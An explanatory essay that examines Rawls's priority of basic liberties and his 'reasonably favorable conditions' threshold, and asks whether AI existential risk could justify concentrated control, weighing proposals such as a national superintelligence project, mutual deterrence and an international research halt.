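# Reasonably favorable conditions and trading basic liberties for security during an AI transition

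## What does Rawls say about giving up liberty for other goods?

The American political philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) held that a short list of freedoms, the basic liberties, comes before other social goods. Under this rule, the priority of liberty, a government may not take these freedoms away to make people richer or to make the country run more smoothly. But the rule binds a society only under "reasonably favorable conditions", which means roughly that the society could establish the basic liberties and let people exercise them fully if it had the political will.

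This condition matters for artificial intelligence (AI). If AI systems come to match or exceed people at most consequential work, the period of change (the AI transition) may bring a risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or oppression from which humanity could never recover. One response would be concentrated control, which puts decisions over advanced AI, and the coercive power to enforce them, in very few hands with weak checks. Such control would probably restrict several of the liberties on Rawls's list. The question is whether his theory forbids it, or whether the danger would itself count as an unfavorable condition and release a government from the rule. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons observe in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Rawls never addressed existential risk, so any answer has to come from principles he framed with other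 cases in mind.

### The two principles and their ranking

The theory first appeared in 1971. In the revised edition, Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, defends two principles for a society's main institutions, such as its constitution, its economy and its legal order. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected in 1973 that the book did not sufficiently explain why anyone would rank liberty first, and that it gave no satisfactory test for adjusting one liberty to another. The reply came in a lecture of 1981, which appeared in a much longer version the following year. There Rawls (1981), in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, states the principles as follows:

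1. Everyone has an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", one that is compatible with a similar scheme for all.
2. Social and economic inequalities must meet two conditions. They must attach to offices and positions that are open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and they must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society".

The older version of the liberty principle had promised "the most extensive total system" of liberties. The new phrase drops the idea that a society should have as much liberty as possible, and asks whether the scheme is adequate to a purpose. (The purpose comes from Rawls's picture of the citizen, explained below.)

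Rawls ranks the liberty principle above the principle on inequalities in what he calls a lexical order, like the order of words in a dictionary, where second letters matter only if the first letters are the same. Suppose *L* measures how fully a society secures the basic liberties and *W* measures how well off its poorest members are. Arrangement A then ranks above arrangement B whenever *L* is higher in A, and *W* matters only when *L* is equal. No gain in *W*, however large, makes up for even a small loss in *L*. Economists usually describe preferences with a continuous utility function, in which enough of one good can compensate for a little less of another. A lexical ranking does not in general fit such a function because it has no rate of exchange between *L* and *W*.

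Rawls knew that a lexical order looks extreme. He thought it could not be strictly correct in general, and offered it as "an illuminating approximation" for certain special but significant conditions. He also saw that it works only if the higher principle makes limited demands that a society can meet, because otherwise the lower principle would never come into play.

Rawls later allowed that a principle of basic needs may come before the liberty principle. Nickel (1994), in *Rethinking Rawls's Theory of Liberty and Rights*, points to the passage in *Political Liberalism* (1993) where he does so. The principle would require a society to meet its citizens' basic needs, at least as far as is necessary for them to understand and use their liberties.

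### The choice behind the veil

Rawls argues for this strict ranking with a thought experiment called the original position. In it, parties must agree on principles of justice on behalf of citizens, and each party tries to do the best it can for the person it represents. A "veil of ignorance" hides that person's class, talents, religion and aims in life from them, but they know general facts about psychology, economics and politics. They choose from a short list drawn from the history of philosophy: Rawls's two principles, utilitarianism (maximize the satisfaction of people's interests), perfectionism (promote human excellence) and intuitionism (balance several principles case by case, with no fixed ranking). Rawls takes the result to be fair because nobody can tailor a principle to their own advantage.

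The parties need some idea of what is good for the people they represent, so Rawls describes citizens as having two moral powers. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, to apply them and normally to want to act from them. The other is the capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form a view of what makes a life worthwhile, to revise it and to pursue it rationally. Anyone who has both powers to the required minimum counts as an equal citizen, and differences of talent above that minimum do not affect this standing. The basic liberties are the social conditions people need to develop and exercise the two powers over a complete life.

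Rawls's argument for liberty of conscience illustrates the reasoning. A party does not know whether the person it represents belongs to a religious majority or minority. It could gamble on a principle that favors the dominant faith, hoping that its person holds that faith. But Rawls says that someone who gambled this way would show that they did not know what a religious or moral conviction was. People treat such convictions as non-negotiable, so the parties secure the liberty rather than risk it for income or position. (In the book he likens their caution to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.) He also argues that people need room to make mistakes if they are to revise their aims.

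Rawls also defends the priority of the basic liberties by appeal to the sense of justice. Everyone's plans go better in a society whose members can rely on one another to act justly, and he thinks a shared sense of justice is a better means to stability than a severe system of punishment, particularly one that endangers the basic liberties. Public commitment to equal liberties also supports people's self-respect. And because the liberties are written directly into the principles of justice, they do not depend on "conjectural calculations" about the net balance of social interests.

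Rawls admits that he reaches an impasse with anyone who holds that all human interests are commensurable, so that there is always some rate of exchange at which it is rational to weigh protecting one against protecting another. In reply, he says, one can only show that the liberties belong to a workable conception of justice that fits the deepest convictions of a democratic society. Anyone who wants to trade liberty for safety from AI may well start from the view that all interests are commensurable.

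### What is on the list, and what is not

The liberty principle does not protect liberty in general. There is a general presumption against restricting conduct without sufficient reason, but the special priority belongs only to the liberties on a list:

- freedom of thought and liberty of conscience;
- the political liberties, such as the right to vote and to hold public office, together with freedom of speech, assembly and association;
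- the freedoms that go with the liberty and integrity of the person, including freedom from physical assault and psychological oppression, and the right to hold personal property;
- the rights and liberties of the rule of law, such as freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure.

Rawls suggests two ways to draw up a list of basic liberties. One is to survey the constitutions of democratic states that have worked well and see which liberties they protect. The other is to ask which liberties people need to develop and exercise the two moral powers.

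The second test explains the most notable omissions from Rawls's list. The list includes personal property because people need some material basis for independence and self-respect. It leaves out the right to own means of production and natural resources, along with certain rights of acquisition and bequest, because Rawls does not think the moral powers depend on them. It also leaves out the socialist counterpart, an equal right to share in the control of such assets. *A Theory of Justice* also excludes freedom of contract in its laissez-faire sense. A country may still protect any of these rights by law, but limiting them does not in itself violate the priority of liberty. The same presumably applies to limits on a company's ownership of its data centers.

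It is less clear whether freedom of movement and free choice of occupation count as basic liberties. Rawls lists these two together, separately from the basic liberties, in his catalogue of primary goods (the things that citizens need whatever their aims). Nickel suggests that Rawls could bring both under the liberty of the person. The classification could matter a good deal to an AI researcher if a government forbids them to work in the field or leave the country.

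Nickel objects that Rawls includes rights against killing, torture and assault under "integrity of the person". He thinks they fit poorly there because a legal ban on murder is not directly a freedom to do anything, and he would give security rights their own category. These rights are necessary because people who face credible threats of violence can enjoy few of their other liberties.

Rawls keeps the list of basic liberties short because each addition risks weakening the protection of the most essential ones. If nearly everything has priority, the liberties will clash constantly and have to be weighed against each other, which brings back the open-ended balancing that the ranking was meant to prevent. Nickel agrees that a long list would weaken the protection it gives, and uses the example of the freedom to go about in a Tarzan suit. A bill of rights need not mention this freedom, because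 people who are safe from assault and arbitrary arrest can already dress as they please.

### Restriction, regulation and the forbidden trades

Basic liberties conflict with one another, so none is absolute. Under Rawls's priority of liberty, a society may limit a basic liberty only for the sake of other basic liberties, and the resulting scheme of liberties must be the same for all citizens.

Rawls distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. In his example of debate, rules of order regulate free speech by settling who speaks and when. Free speech could not serve its purpose without them, because not everyone can speak at once and two groups cannot use the same hall at the same hour for different ends. A ban on arguing for a certain religious or political doctrine restricts free speech, as does a ban on discussing facts that bear on whether the society's institutions are just.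 Regulation is consistent with the priority of the basic liberties as long as it preserves what Rawls calls the "central range of application" of each liberty, the core that people need for the two moral powers. He thinks that under reasonably favorable conditions some workable scheme can protect the central range of every basic liberty together. He bases this on both the conception of the person and the historical experience of democratic institutions.

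Two examples show what the rule excludes. A government may not deny a social group equal political liberties on the grounds that the group would use its votes to block policies needed for economic efficiency and growth. Nor, even in wartime, may it adopt a draft that discriminates between groups of citizens on the grounds that this is the least socially disadvantageous way to raise an army. Economic growth and a less disadvantageous way to raise an army are not the kinds of goods that can justify denying a basic liberty.

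Rawls says the rule holds even when the people who benefit are the same people whose liberties the government limits. *A Theory of Justice* describes a hypothetical case in which citizens seem willing to give up certain political rights because the economic returns are significant. The two principles rule out that exchange as well.

### Two arguments for concentrated control

The ban on such exchanges belongs to what Rawls regards as a special case. Behind the two principles stands a looser one, the general conception of justice. It treats liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect alike, and asks for an equal distribution of them all unless an unequal one would be to everyone's advantage. On the general conception people may give up some liberty if they gain enough of something else. This opens the way to what may be called the unfavorable-conditions argument:

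1. The priority of liberty holds only under reasonably favorable conditions. Where conditions are unfavorable, people may exchange liberties for other goods if everyone benefits.
2. The risk of catastrophe from advanced AI makes conditions unfavorable.
3. Concentrated control of AI would avert the catastrophe, which would benefit everyone.
4. So concentrated control is permissible, at least while the danger lasts.

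Rawls supplies the first premise. To support the second, defenders can point out that his account of what determines the conditions (a society's culture, its skill in running institutions, its level of wealth) ends with the words "and no doubt by other things as well". A technology that could kill everyone might be one of those other things. Defenders can also cite the principle of basic needs, since staying alive is presumably the most basic need. Porter and Gibbons raise a similar premise as an objection to their own view, that existential risk threatens every society at all times and so conditions are never favorable, but they reject it.

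Their own view is nearer to another argument, which leaves the priority of liberty standing and claims to satisfy it:

1. A society may limit a basic liberty for the sake of other basic liberties.
2. An existential catastrophe would destroy all the basic liberties, for everyone and permanently.
3. Concentrated control would avert the catastrophe, at the cost of limiting some basic liberties.
4. So concentrated control is permissible even where the priority of liberty holds in full.

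Porter and Gibbons make a narrower case of this kind. They define existential risks by the permanent loss of humanity's ability to develop and exercise the two moral powers, and they list misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human values) as a possible though disputed example. The parties in the original position would care greatly about such risks. They would also know that voters are often ignorant and irrational, and that elected politicians tend to favor the short term. Porter and Gibbons therefore doubt that democracy always keeps existential risk as low as possible, and they argue that citizens might gain by accepting a lesser political liberty in return for better protection of their lives and other liberties. They conclude that the parties have significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to drop equal political liberty as a requirement of justice. The parties would keep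 the rest of Rawls's two principles, including liberty of conscience, so Porter and Gibbons are not defending autocracy. Their argument would have to go a good deal further to support concentrated control with weak checks.

Suppose a government postpones elections for ten years and puts every AI laboratory under a small council with its own police. Defenders who use the unfavorable-conditions argument hold that the ban on trading basic liberties for other goods no longer applies, so they may count anything of value as a benefit, including lives saved and prosperity kept. Those who use the other argument accept the ban, so they have to show that the measure leaves people's basic liberties better protected than they would have been without it. Both groups need the premise that the council would prevent the catastrophe.

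## What would controlling advanced AI ask people to give up?

The main plans for controlling advanced AI differ over who should be in charge of it. One plan would have a single government-led project develop the technology. Another would have rival powers hold each other back with threats of sabotage and keep AI chips away from terrorists. A third would stop development by international agreement until it is safe to continue. A more modest plan would have governments license and audit the firms that build AI systems. None of these plans requires a government to suspend elections, but some would restrict other liberties on Rawls's list, such as the freedom to publish.

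The plans also create different kinds of power. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) suggests measuring one agent's power over others by its degree (how large and robust the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life it reaches) and its concentration (how many people the agent has power over). A regulator that can close a data center may have a lot of power over one firm and very little over anyone else.

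### A single national project

Superintelligence is AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some Americans want their government to build it first, in a program like the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund such a program to acquire artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks).

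Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose such a project in *The Manhattan Trap*, but they begin with its advocates' reasons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called in 2024 for a coalition of democracies to achieve military superiority through AI. These advocates think the democracies have to win the race if an authoritarian state would otherwise win it. Their reasoning resembles the argument that a government may limit some liberties to protect all of them, since a democracy would concentrate power to prevent a dictatorship from holding it permanently.

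In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe and oppose one version of the project, in which the government would use the Defense Production Act to channel AI chips to a desert compound staffed by top researchers. The people in charge would have power over other countries and, if the system worked, over their fellow citizens. It is hard to say how long this power would last, but Hendrycks and his coauthors think the winner's advantage might persist for years or indefinitely after the race ends.

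Katzke and Futerman argue that if the advocates' assumptions are right, the race is very dangerous. If superintelligence could cancel out a rival's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Secrecy would probably not prevent an attack, because a project this large would show up in energy use and supply chains. And if spies could copy the work, the lead would disappear.

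The same assumptions raise the risk that people lose control of the system. A rival could keep pace with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability. That leap would leave little time to develop ways to control the system, and a race gives each side a reason to spend less on developing them.

The most important objection for liberty concerns power at home, because it applies even if the project succeeds. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely. Liberal democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people, who would have built the system quickly, in secret and without public input. This part of their case is theoretical, since nobody has such a system. On the risk of war, they can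 also cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly resorted to military conflict.

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between holding back and racing as a simple game. If two states both hold back, each gets 10, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is greater than 1/9, so fairly weak evidence of the rival's restraint would be enough to make it rational.

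These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the value of racing while the rival holds back. Someone who expects the project to stay safe and democratic might value that outcome at more than 10, in which case racing would be better whatever the rival did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma. Fear can lead to the same choice. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will go ahead. The dispute over a national project therefore depends largely on whether states can verify each other's restraint, and on how likely a project that won the race would be to stay under democratic control.

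### Deterrence abroad and rules for firms at home

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a bid for superintelligence would provoke sabotage, and they want this threat to sustain a stable standoff. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead could begin with espionage, move to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks, and, as a last resort, bomb data centers. Each side knows this, which should deter both from seeking a monopoly.

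In this plan, several major powers hold power over one another's AI projects, and fear of retaliation is the main check on each. Hendrycks and his coauthors would add clear rules for escalation, data centers far from cities, and inspections that let a state show that its AI projects are harmless. They hope the standoff would give way to slow AI development under international supervision, with an agreement to share the benefits, rather than last for decades.

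The rest of the plan resembles existing controls on nuclear and chemical materials. Sellers of high-end AI chips would need a license that names the recipient, and officials would visit data centers to check that the chips were still there. The chips could report their location and stop working if someone moved them to an unauthorized country. Governments would limit the public release of model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained system behaves) for models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks. For domestic AI companies, Hendrycks and his coauthors prefer light legislation, such as mandatory testing and clearer liability, to nationalization.

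A stricter version of this approach would require a license to develop the most advanced models, with audits to check that the developer kept to its terms. A domestic regulator would then have power over a small number of firms, presumably subject to the courts and to repeal of the law by the legislature. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, doubt that this would be enough, because nobody, including a regulator, yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably share human values.

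Some of the burdens of deterrence would fall on people who work in AI. Hendrycks and his coauthors note that a state could spy on most AI companies through an undisclosed flaw in iPhones or the messaging program Slack, and could extort insiders into tampering with a model. The law limits background checks to prevent discrimination, and they would relax those limits so that companies could vet employees more thoroughly. But they oppose removing all foreign staff. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. Anyone who stayed might have to move to an isolated site.

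### An international halt

Scher and his coauthors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and they have drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. People could keep using existing AI systems, and research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue.

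The draft starts with limits on computing. Governments would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for any run above 10²². The higher limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations by the authors' estimate. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s (a type of advanced AI chip) would have to keep it in a monitored facility, although they could still own it. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

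Limits on computing would not be enough if researchers kept finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of control, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate. After three years it would be 27 times lower, which is less than one H100. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think this would be wrong even if it were possible, so they also propose stopping the research.

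Under the draft, governments would prohibit the research that leads most directly to superintelligence and monitor closely related work. They could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, and they would have to penalize people who carried it out. A footnote suggests that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The paper estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences.

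The United States and China would run the system through an Executive Council, which other countries might later join. A technical body would administer the rules, and either country could veto its decisions. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft also protects whistleblowers and cancels any confidentiality agreement that would silence them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, others could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

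These checks work better against small countries than against the two powers in charge, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected site requires the Council's unanimous approval, so either power could block an inspection on its own territory, though each would also have its own intelligence services watching the other. The Council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent. A country that objected could leave after a year's notice but would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The treaty has no end date. Under the proposal, leaders might lift the restrictions once researchers had a multi-year record of solving AI safety problems and governments had controls against misuse.

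Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the present course is much worse for liberty, because a private company may build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. The treaty would give governments time to prepare, and narrow legal authority and transparency could reduce the danger of abuse. This reply is reasonable if one expects superintelligence soon, but less convincing to someone who doubts it is coming and so compares the treaty with ordinary politics. It also does not settle whether a treaty with weaker powers would work as well.

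Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that a promise to join any halt means little unless other states can check it and use force if someone breaks it, because militaries want the capabilities a halt would forbid. The draft treaty provides for both verification and force, which answers part of the objection, but it would still need two rivals to open their data centers to each other.

The political will for a halt may have to come from something other than fear of extinction. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggest that workers who lose their jobs to AI could force governments to ban frontier research. These workers would be exercising their political liberties, through unions and mass protest. But the strategy may require its supporters to let automation hurt people first, perhaps even to speed it up, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that it could fail if the public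 found out about it.

### Which measures touch a basic liberty?

The priority of liberty applies only where a measure affects a basic liberty. A single plan usually contains several kinds of measure, so it helps to sort the measures individually. The table below does this for the main measures in these plans, using Rawls's list of basic liberties and his distinction between regulating a liberty and restricting it. Some of the entries are open to dispute.

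| Measure | Who proposes or describes it | What it does to basic liberties |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses and location tracking for AI chips | Hendrycks and colleagues | Touches none |
| Mandatory testing and liability rules for developers | Hendrycks and colleagues | Touches none |
| Monitored facilities for large chip clusters | Scher and colleagues | Touches none |
| A cap on the size of training runs | Scher and colleagues | Touches none, unless training a model counts as protected inquiry |
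| Limits on releasing dangerous model weights | Hendrycks and colleagues | Touches none if weights are a product; restricts a liberty if they are protected speech |
| Inspection of a suspected site on credible information | Scher and colleagues | Regulates, if the grounds are clear and someone independent can review them |
| Background checks on staff | Hendrycks and colleagues | Regulates at most, if everyone faces the same test |
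| Interviews with researchers and tracking of their jobs | Scher and colleagues | Regulates if voluntary or based on suspicion; otherwise restricts |
| A ban on pursuing, teaching or publishing certain research | Scher and colleagues | Restricts |
| Secret development of superintelligence by the state | Katzke and Futerman, as critics | Restricts, by keeping a major public decision from citizens |
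| Spying on developers' staff and extorting insiders | Hendrycks and colleagues | Restricts |
| Suspending elections | None of them | Would restrict |

The first four measures would cost companies a good deal of money, and the cap on training would delay products that many people want. But Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include ownership of the means of production, so an ordinary reason such as public safety is enough for a legislature to limit a company's right to train a larger model or choose who it sells chips to. The priority of liberty therefore does not apply to a large part of AI regulation, and a legislature can adopt such measures without showing that conditions are unfavorable or that the measures protect a basic liberty.

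Whether the measures in the middle of the table respect basic liberties depends on how officials carry them out. If the Council has credible information about a hidden data center, searching the building is compatible with freedom from arbitrary seizure. The draft treaty also lets officials search people and vehicles leaving the site before the inspection begins. Searching a cleaner on the way home is harder to defend, and the case for it would depend on how brief and limited the search was. Similarly, a background check that applies the same standard to everyone differs from a rule that excludes all Chinese nationals. Scher and his coauthors do not specify whether a researcher could refuse to be interviewed by American or Chinese officials. If refusal brought a penalty, the state would be compelling people to answer questions without suspecting them of anything.

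The ban on research and publication is the clearest restriction in the draft treaty, because it forbids people to pursue or share certain ideas. In Lazar's terms, the state's power over a researcher would be high in degree but fairly narrow in scope, since it would mainly concern their work. The ban would apply directly to thousands or tens of thousands of people, a very small part of any population, but it would also affect their readers. Citizens who cannot see research on AI capabilities may find it harder to judge whether the ban is still necessary. Under the draft, the technical body may publish detailed test results if its director thinks this could be necessary to reduce the risk of extinction, so the public would depend on an official's judgment for some of the evidence.

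Espionage raises a different difficulty because Rawls's two principles apply to the institutions of a single society, and a government would mostly spy on foreign companies. Still, a person whose phone a foreign agency hacks, or whom it extorts, loses the same protection. The American government may also want to watch American citizens at American companies for signs of foreign pressure.

The risk to the political liberties is less direct. A national project could keep every election and still leave people with less to decide by voting, because a few officials would control the country's most powerful technology and voters would know little about it. Under the treaty, citizens of a small member country would keep their vote, but a Council on which their government had no seat would set the rules on AI.

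## When are conditions "reasonably favorable"?

A ban on publishing certain AI research restricts a basic liberty. If the priority of liberty holds, a government can defend the ban only by showing that it protects other basic liberties. Supporters of the unfavorable-conditions argument think the government need not show this, because the danger from AI means the priority of liberty does not hold. Whether they are right depends on the threshold Rawls set for that priority to apply. He described it several times over about twenty years, and the descriptions differ in ways that affect the argument.

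### The threshold in Rawls's texts

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls applies the general conception, which requires only that everyone benefit, until a society can establish the basic liberties effectively. After that, the strict ranking applies.

Before that point a society may restrict liberty, but Rawls allows this only to the extent necessary to reach the point where it can lift the restrictions. Suppose a poor country closes its newspapers because a foreign investor dislikes them, and everyone's income rises. The general conception, taken alone, seems to allow this exchange. Rawls's condition forbids it unless closing the newspapers is a necessary step towards a society that can protect all the basic liberties. So the first premise of the unfavorable-conditions argument, that people may exchange liberties for any goods that benefit everyone, is broader than what Rawls grants in these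 passages.

He also thinks it is harder to justify setting aside some liberties than others. He says unequal political liberty might conceivably have been a permissible adjustment to eighteenth-century circumstances, but serfdom, slavery and religious intolerance were not. A government that appealed to unfavorable conditions could therefore defend delaying elections more easily than persecuting a religion.

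Rawls assigns these cases to nonideal theory, the part of a theory of justice that deals with injustice and unfavorable conditions. The parties in the original position choose the strict ranking assuming that their society can become just, and he concedes that the ranking may not hold otherwise. He still expects a society below the threshold to be able to use it to decide which injustices to remove first. In the most extreme cases, he thinks the priority rules will fail and there may be no satisfactory answer.

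Rawls gives his fullest definition in the lecture on the basic liberties. Conditions are reasonably favorable when social circumstances "permit the effective establishment and the full exercise of these liberties", provided that the political will exists. These circumstances depend on a society's culture, how well its traditions and experience have prepared it to run institutions, and its wealth, which "need not be especially high". He takes it as evident that conditions in the United States were reasonably favorable. Whether Americans had the political will was a separate question, and he thought that helping to create it was part of the political task.

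### Capacity, danger and political will

Under this definition, conditions are favorable when citizens and officials could have the basic liberties in place if they all wanted them. On this capacity reading, the threshold depends on what a society can do, and danger matters only where it stops the society's institutions from working. An earthquake that destroyed the courts in one region could make conditions there unfavorable for a time, but a forecast of an earthquake could not.

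Two details of the lecture support the capacity reading. First, Rawls rules out a discriminatory draft even in wartime, so war does not in itself suspend the priority of liberty. Second, he thought conditions in his country were clearly favorable when he gave the lecture in 1981, although the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads between them and a war could have killed much of both countries' populations. The second detail is indirect evidence, since he did not discuss the nuclear danger in that passage and may not have had it in mind.

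The clause about political will rules out one easy argument that conditions are unfavorable. Suppose a legislature could pass safety rules for AI companies but declines to, perhaps because the companies fund its members' campaigns. The resulting danger comes from a lack of will, so it does not make conditions unfavorable. Otherwise, a government could escape the priority of liberty by neglecting its own duties.

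Will and conditions are not always easy to separate. Rawls counts culture among the conditions, but a political culture in which officials habitually ignore the courts looks much like a lack of will. His test also concerns the will of a single society. If a rival state is building a dangerous AI system, the people it threatens may be unable to stop it however much they care about liberty. A foreign threat can therefore count as one of a society's conditions, while a domestic company's recklessness usually does not. But on the capacity reading, even a foreign threat makes conditions unfavorable only if it prevents the society from establishing the liberties.

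### The case that a threat to survival is enough

Those who think danger alone can make conditions unfavorable may appeal to the words "full exercise". Rawls ties the basic liberties to the use of the moral powers over a complete life, and he mentions the social conditions necessary for the "enduring exercise" of the liberties. If AI has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone within a generation, a young person has at least a one-in-five chance of not living a complete life. A society facing this risk may have excellent courts and a free press, but it cannot guarantee that anyone's liberties will last. Rawls also leaves his list of determining factors open, so it seems a threat to everyone's survival could be added.

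Rawls's principle of basic needs further supports the case for concentrated control. He allows that this principle may take priority over the basic liberties when people could not otherwise use them. People must be alive to use their liberties, so protection from extinction seems to qualify. If it does, defenders of concentrated control do not need to show that conditions are unfavorable, because survival would take priority over liberty even in a rich society whose institutions worked well.

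They could also cite a case from *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagines city-states that have always killed their prisoners of war and now agree by treaty to enslave them instead. He thinks this could be defensible as an improvement on the old custom, if the slavery is not hereditary, the treatment is not too severe and everyone runs the risk of capture. If slavery can be an improvement on death, a few years of concentrated control might seem a small sacrifice to prevent everyone's death.

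The main difficulty for this reading is saying how much danger makes conditions unfavorable. Everyone faces some risk of early death from disease, traffic or war. If any such risk counted, conditions would never be favorable and the priority of liberty would never apply. Defenders need a cut-off, such as one chance in ten over a decade, but Rawls gives neither a number nor a way to find one. His open list does not help them much either, because a new item belongs on it only if it affects whether a society can establish and exercise the liberties.

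The principle of basic needs has a similar problem. If survival had absolute priority, a government would have to accept any loss of liberty for the slightest reduction in the risk of death. It might impose a permanent curfew to prevent road accidents. Rawls thought that a strict ranking works only if the higher principle makes limited demands, so the principle of basic needs is more naturally read as requiring a decent minimum of food, shelter, health care and physical safety. A society can provide this minimum while facing an uncertain catastrophe. The prisoners of war differ because they would certainly die under the old custom, whereas citizens who accept concentrated control give up liberty for certain to reduce a risk of unknown size.

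The capacity reading therefore fits Rawls's texts better, but the appeal to a complete life is somewhat persuasive when the risk is very high. If a catastrophe were nearly certain within five years, it would be odd to call conditions favorable because the courts were still open.

### Why would liberty come first above the threshold?

Such a threshold needs a justification. If people may give up some liberty for wealth while their country is poor, it is not obvious why they must stop when it becomes slightly richer.

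In the 1971 edition of his book, Rawls borrowed an idea from economics to argue that as a society grows richer, further wealth matters less to people and their interest in liberty becomes stronger. Beyond some point, it would be irrational for the parties in the original position to accept less liberty in return for more wealth.

This argument shows only that the richer people are, the more extra income they need to make up for lost liberty. Suppose the value of a person's situation is *L* + ln *W*, where *L* measures their liberty, *W* is their yearly income and ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra dollar then adds less than the one before. To make up for the loss of one unit of liberty, the person's income must grow by a factor of about 2.7. Someone who earns $10,000 would need roughly $17,000 more, and someone who earns $100,000 would need roughly $172,000 more. A large enough gain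 in income is always sufficient, whereas a strict ranking requires that no gain could be.

Critics doubted that rational people would rank liberty so high. The political philosopher Brian Barry called the strict ranking "outlandishly extreme" and Hart called it "dogmatic", as Taylor recounts in *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty* (2003). Hart pointed out that people who cared little about politics might prefer to live under an authoritarian government if it made them much richer. They could then take their liberties back once they were rich. Proposals to suspend some liberties until the AI transition is over have the same form, with safety in place of wealth.

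Hart also considered a reply based on the worst outcome. A legal ban on practicing one's religion is probably worse for a believer than missing a large material gain is for a fairly poor person, if getting the gain would have meant giving up a religious liberty they cared little about. Hart did not think this could support a general rule against limiting any basic liberty, even temporarily.

Rawls came to regard his 1971 argument as a serious mistake. In the revised edition, he relies instead on a hierarchy of interests. People's highest-order interest is in being free to form and revise their aims, whereas wealth mostly helps them pursue aims they already have. This explains why there is a threshold. People need a certain level of material security before they can form and revise their aims at all, so a very poor society may sometimes restrict the basic liberties. Above that level, more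 wealth gives people better means to their ends, and the parties will not endanger people's freedom to choose their ends for the sake of better means.

This reply concedes something to Hart, because Rawls says in the lecture that the priority of liberty rests on a recognizably liberal conception of citizens as free and equal persons, not on rational interests alone. Free and equal persons cooperate on terms that each can accept without resentment or humiliation. The argument will not persuade someone who rejects this conception, or who accepts it but cares more about staying alive than about being free to revise their aims.

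### Taylor's version of the argument

Taylor agrees that the argument for the priority of liberty should rest on the hierarchy of interests, but thinks Rawls left the argument incomplete. In his view, Rawls often shows that a liberty serves a very important interest and then concludes, without further argument, that the liberty has absolute priority. Self-respect is an example. Taylor (2014), in *The Priority of Liberty*, grants that citizens need equal liberties to respect themselves. But a small restriction that applied to everyone, such as a ban on Holocaust denial, would probably do their self-respect little harm. For the liberties to have absolute priority, they must be necessary for an interest that itself has absolute priority.

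Taylor finds this interest in the moral philosophy of Immanuel Kant, for whom autonomy means acting on principles one gives oneself. People exercise a form of autonomy when they step back from their desires, decide which ones to keep and arrange them into a plan of life. Someone who gave up this ability for comfort would let impulse and circumstance run their life, and Taylor thinks no amount of comfort could make up for that. People need freedom of thought and speech to exercise this ability because they cannot choose well among ideas they are not allowed to discuss. Freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest gives them the safety they need to reflect.

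He then distinguishes three places where the threshold might lie:

- The formal threshold requires enough wealth for courts, police and a legal system that can protect the basic liberties.
- The weak substantive threshold also requires the things people need to form a plan of life, such as schools, media, public forums and some leisure.
- The strong substantive threshold adds what they need to carry out their plans, such as professional training and start-up funds for businesses.

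Taylor rejects the strong threshold because it would let a government sacrifice people's freedom to choose their aims in order to help them achieve those aims. He prefers the weak threshold to the formal one because the liberties are valuable for helping people form their plans. Where a temporary restriction would serve that purpose better, he says that insisting on the liberties would "fetishize" them.

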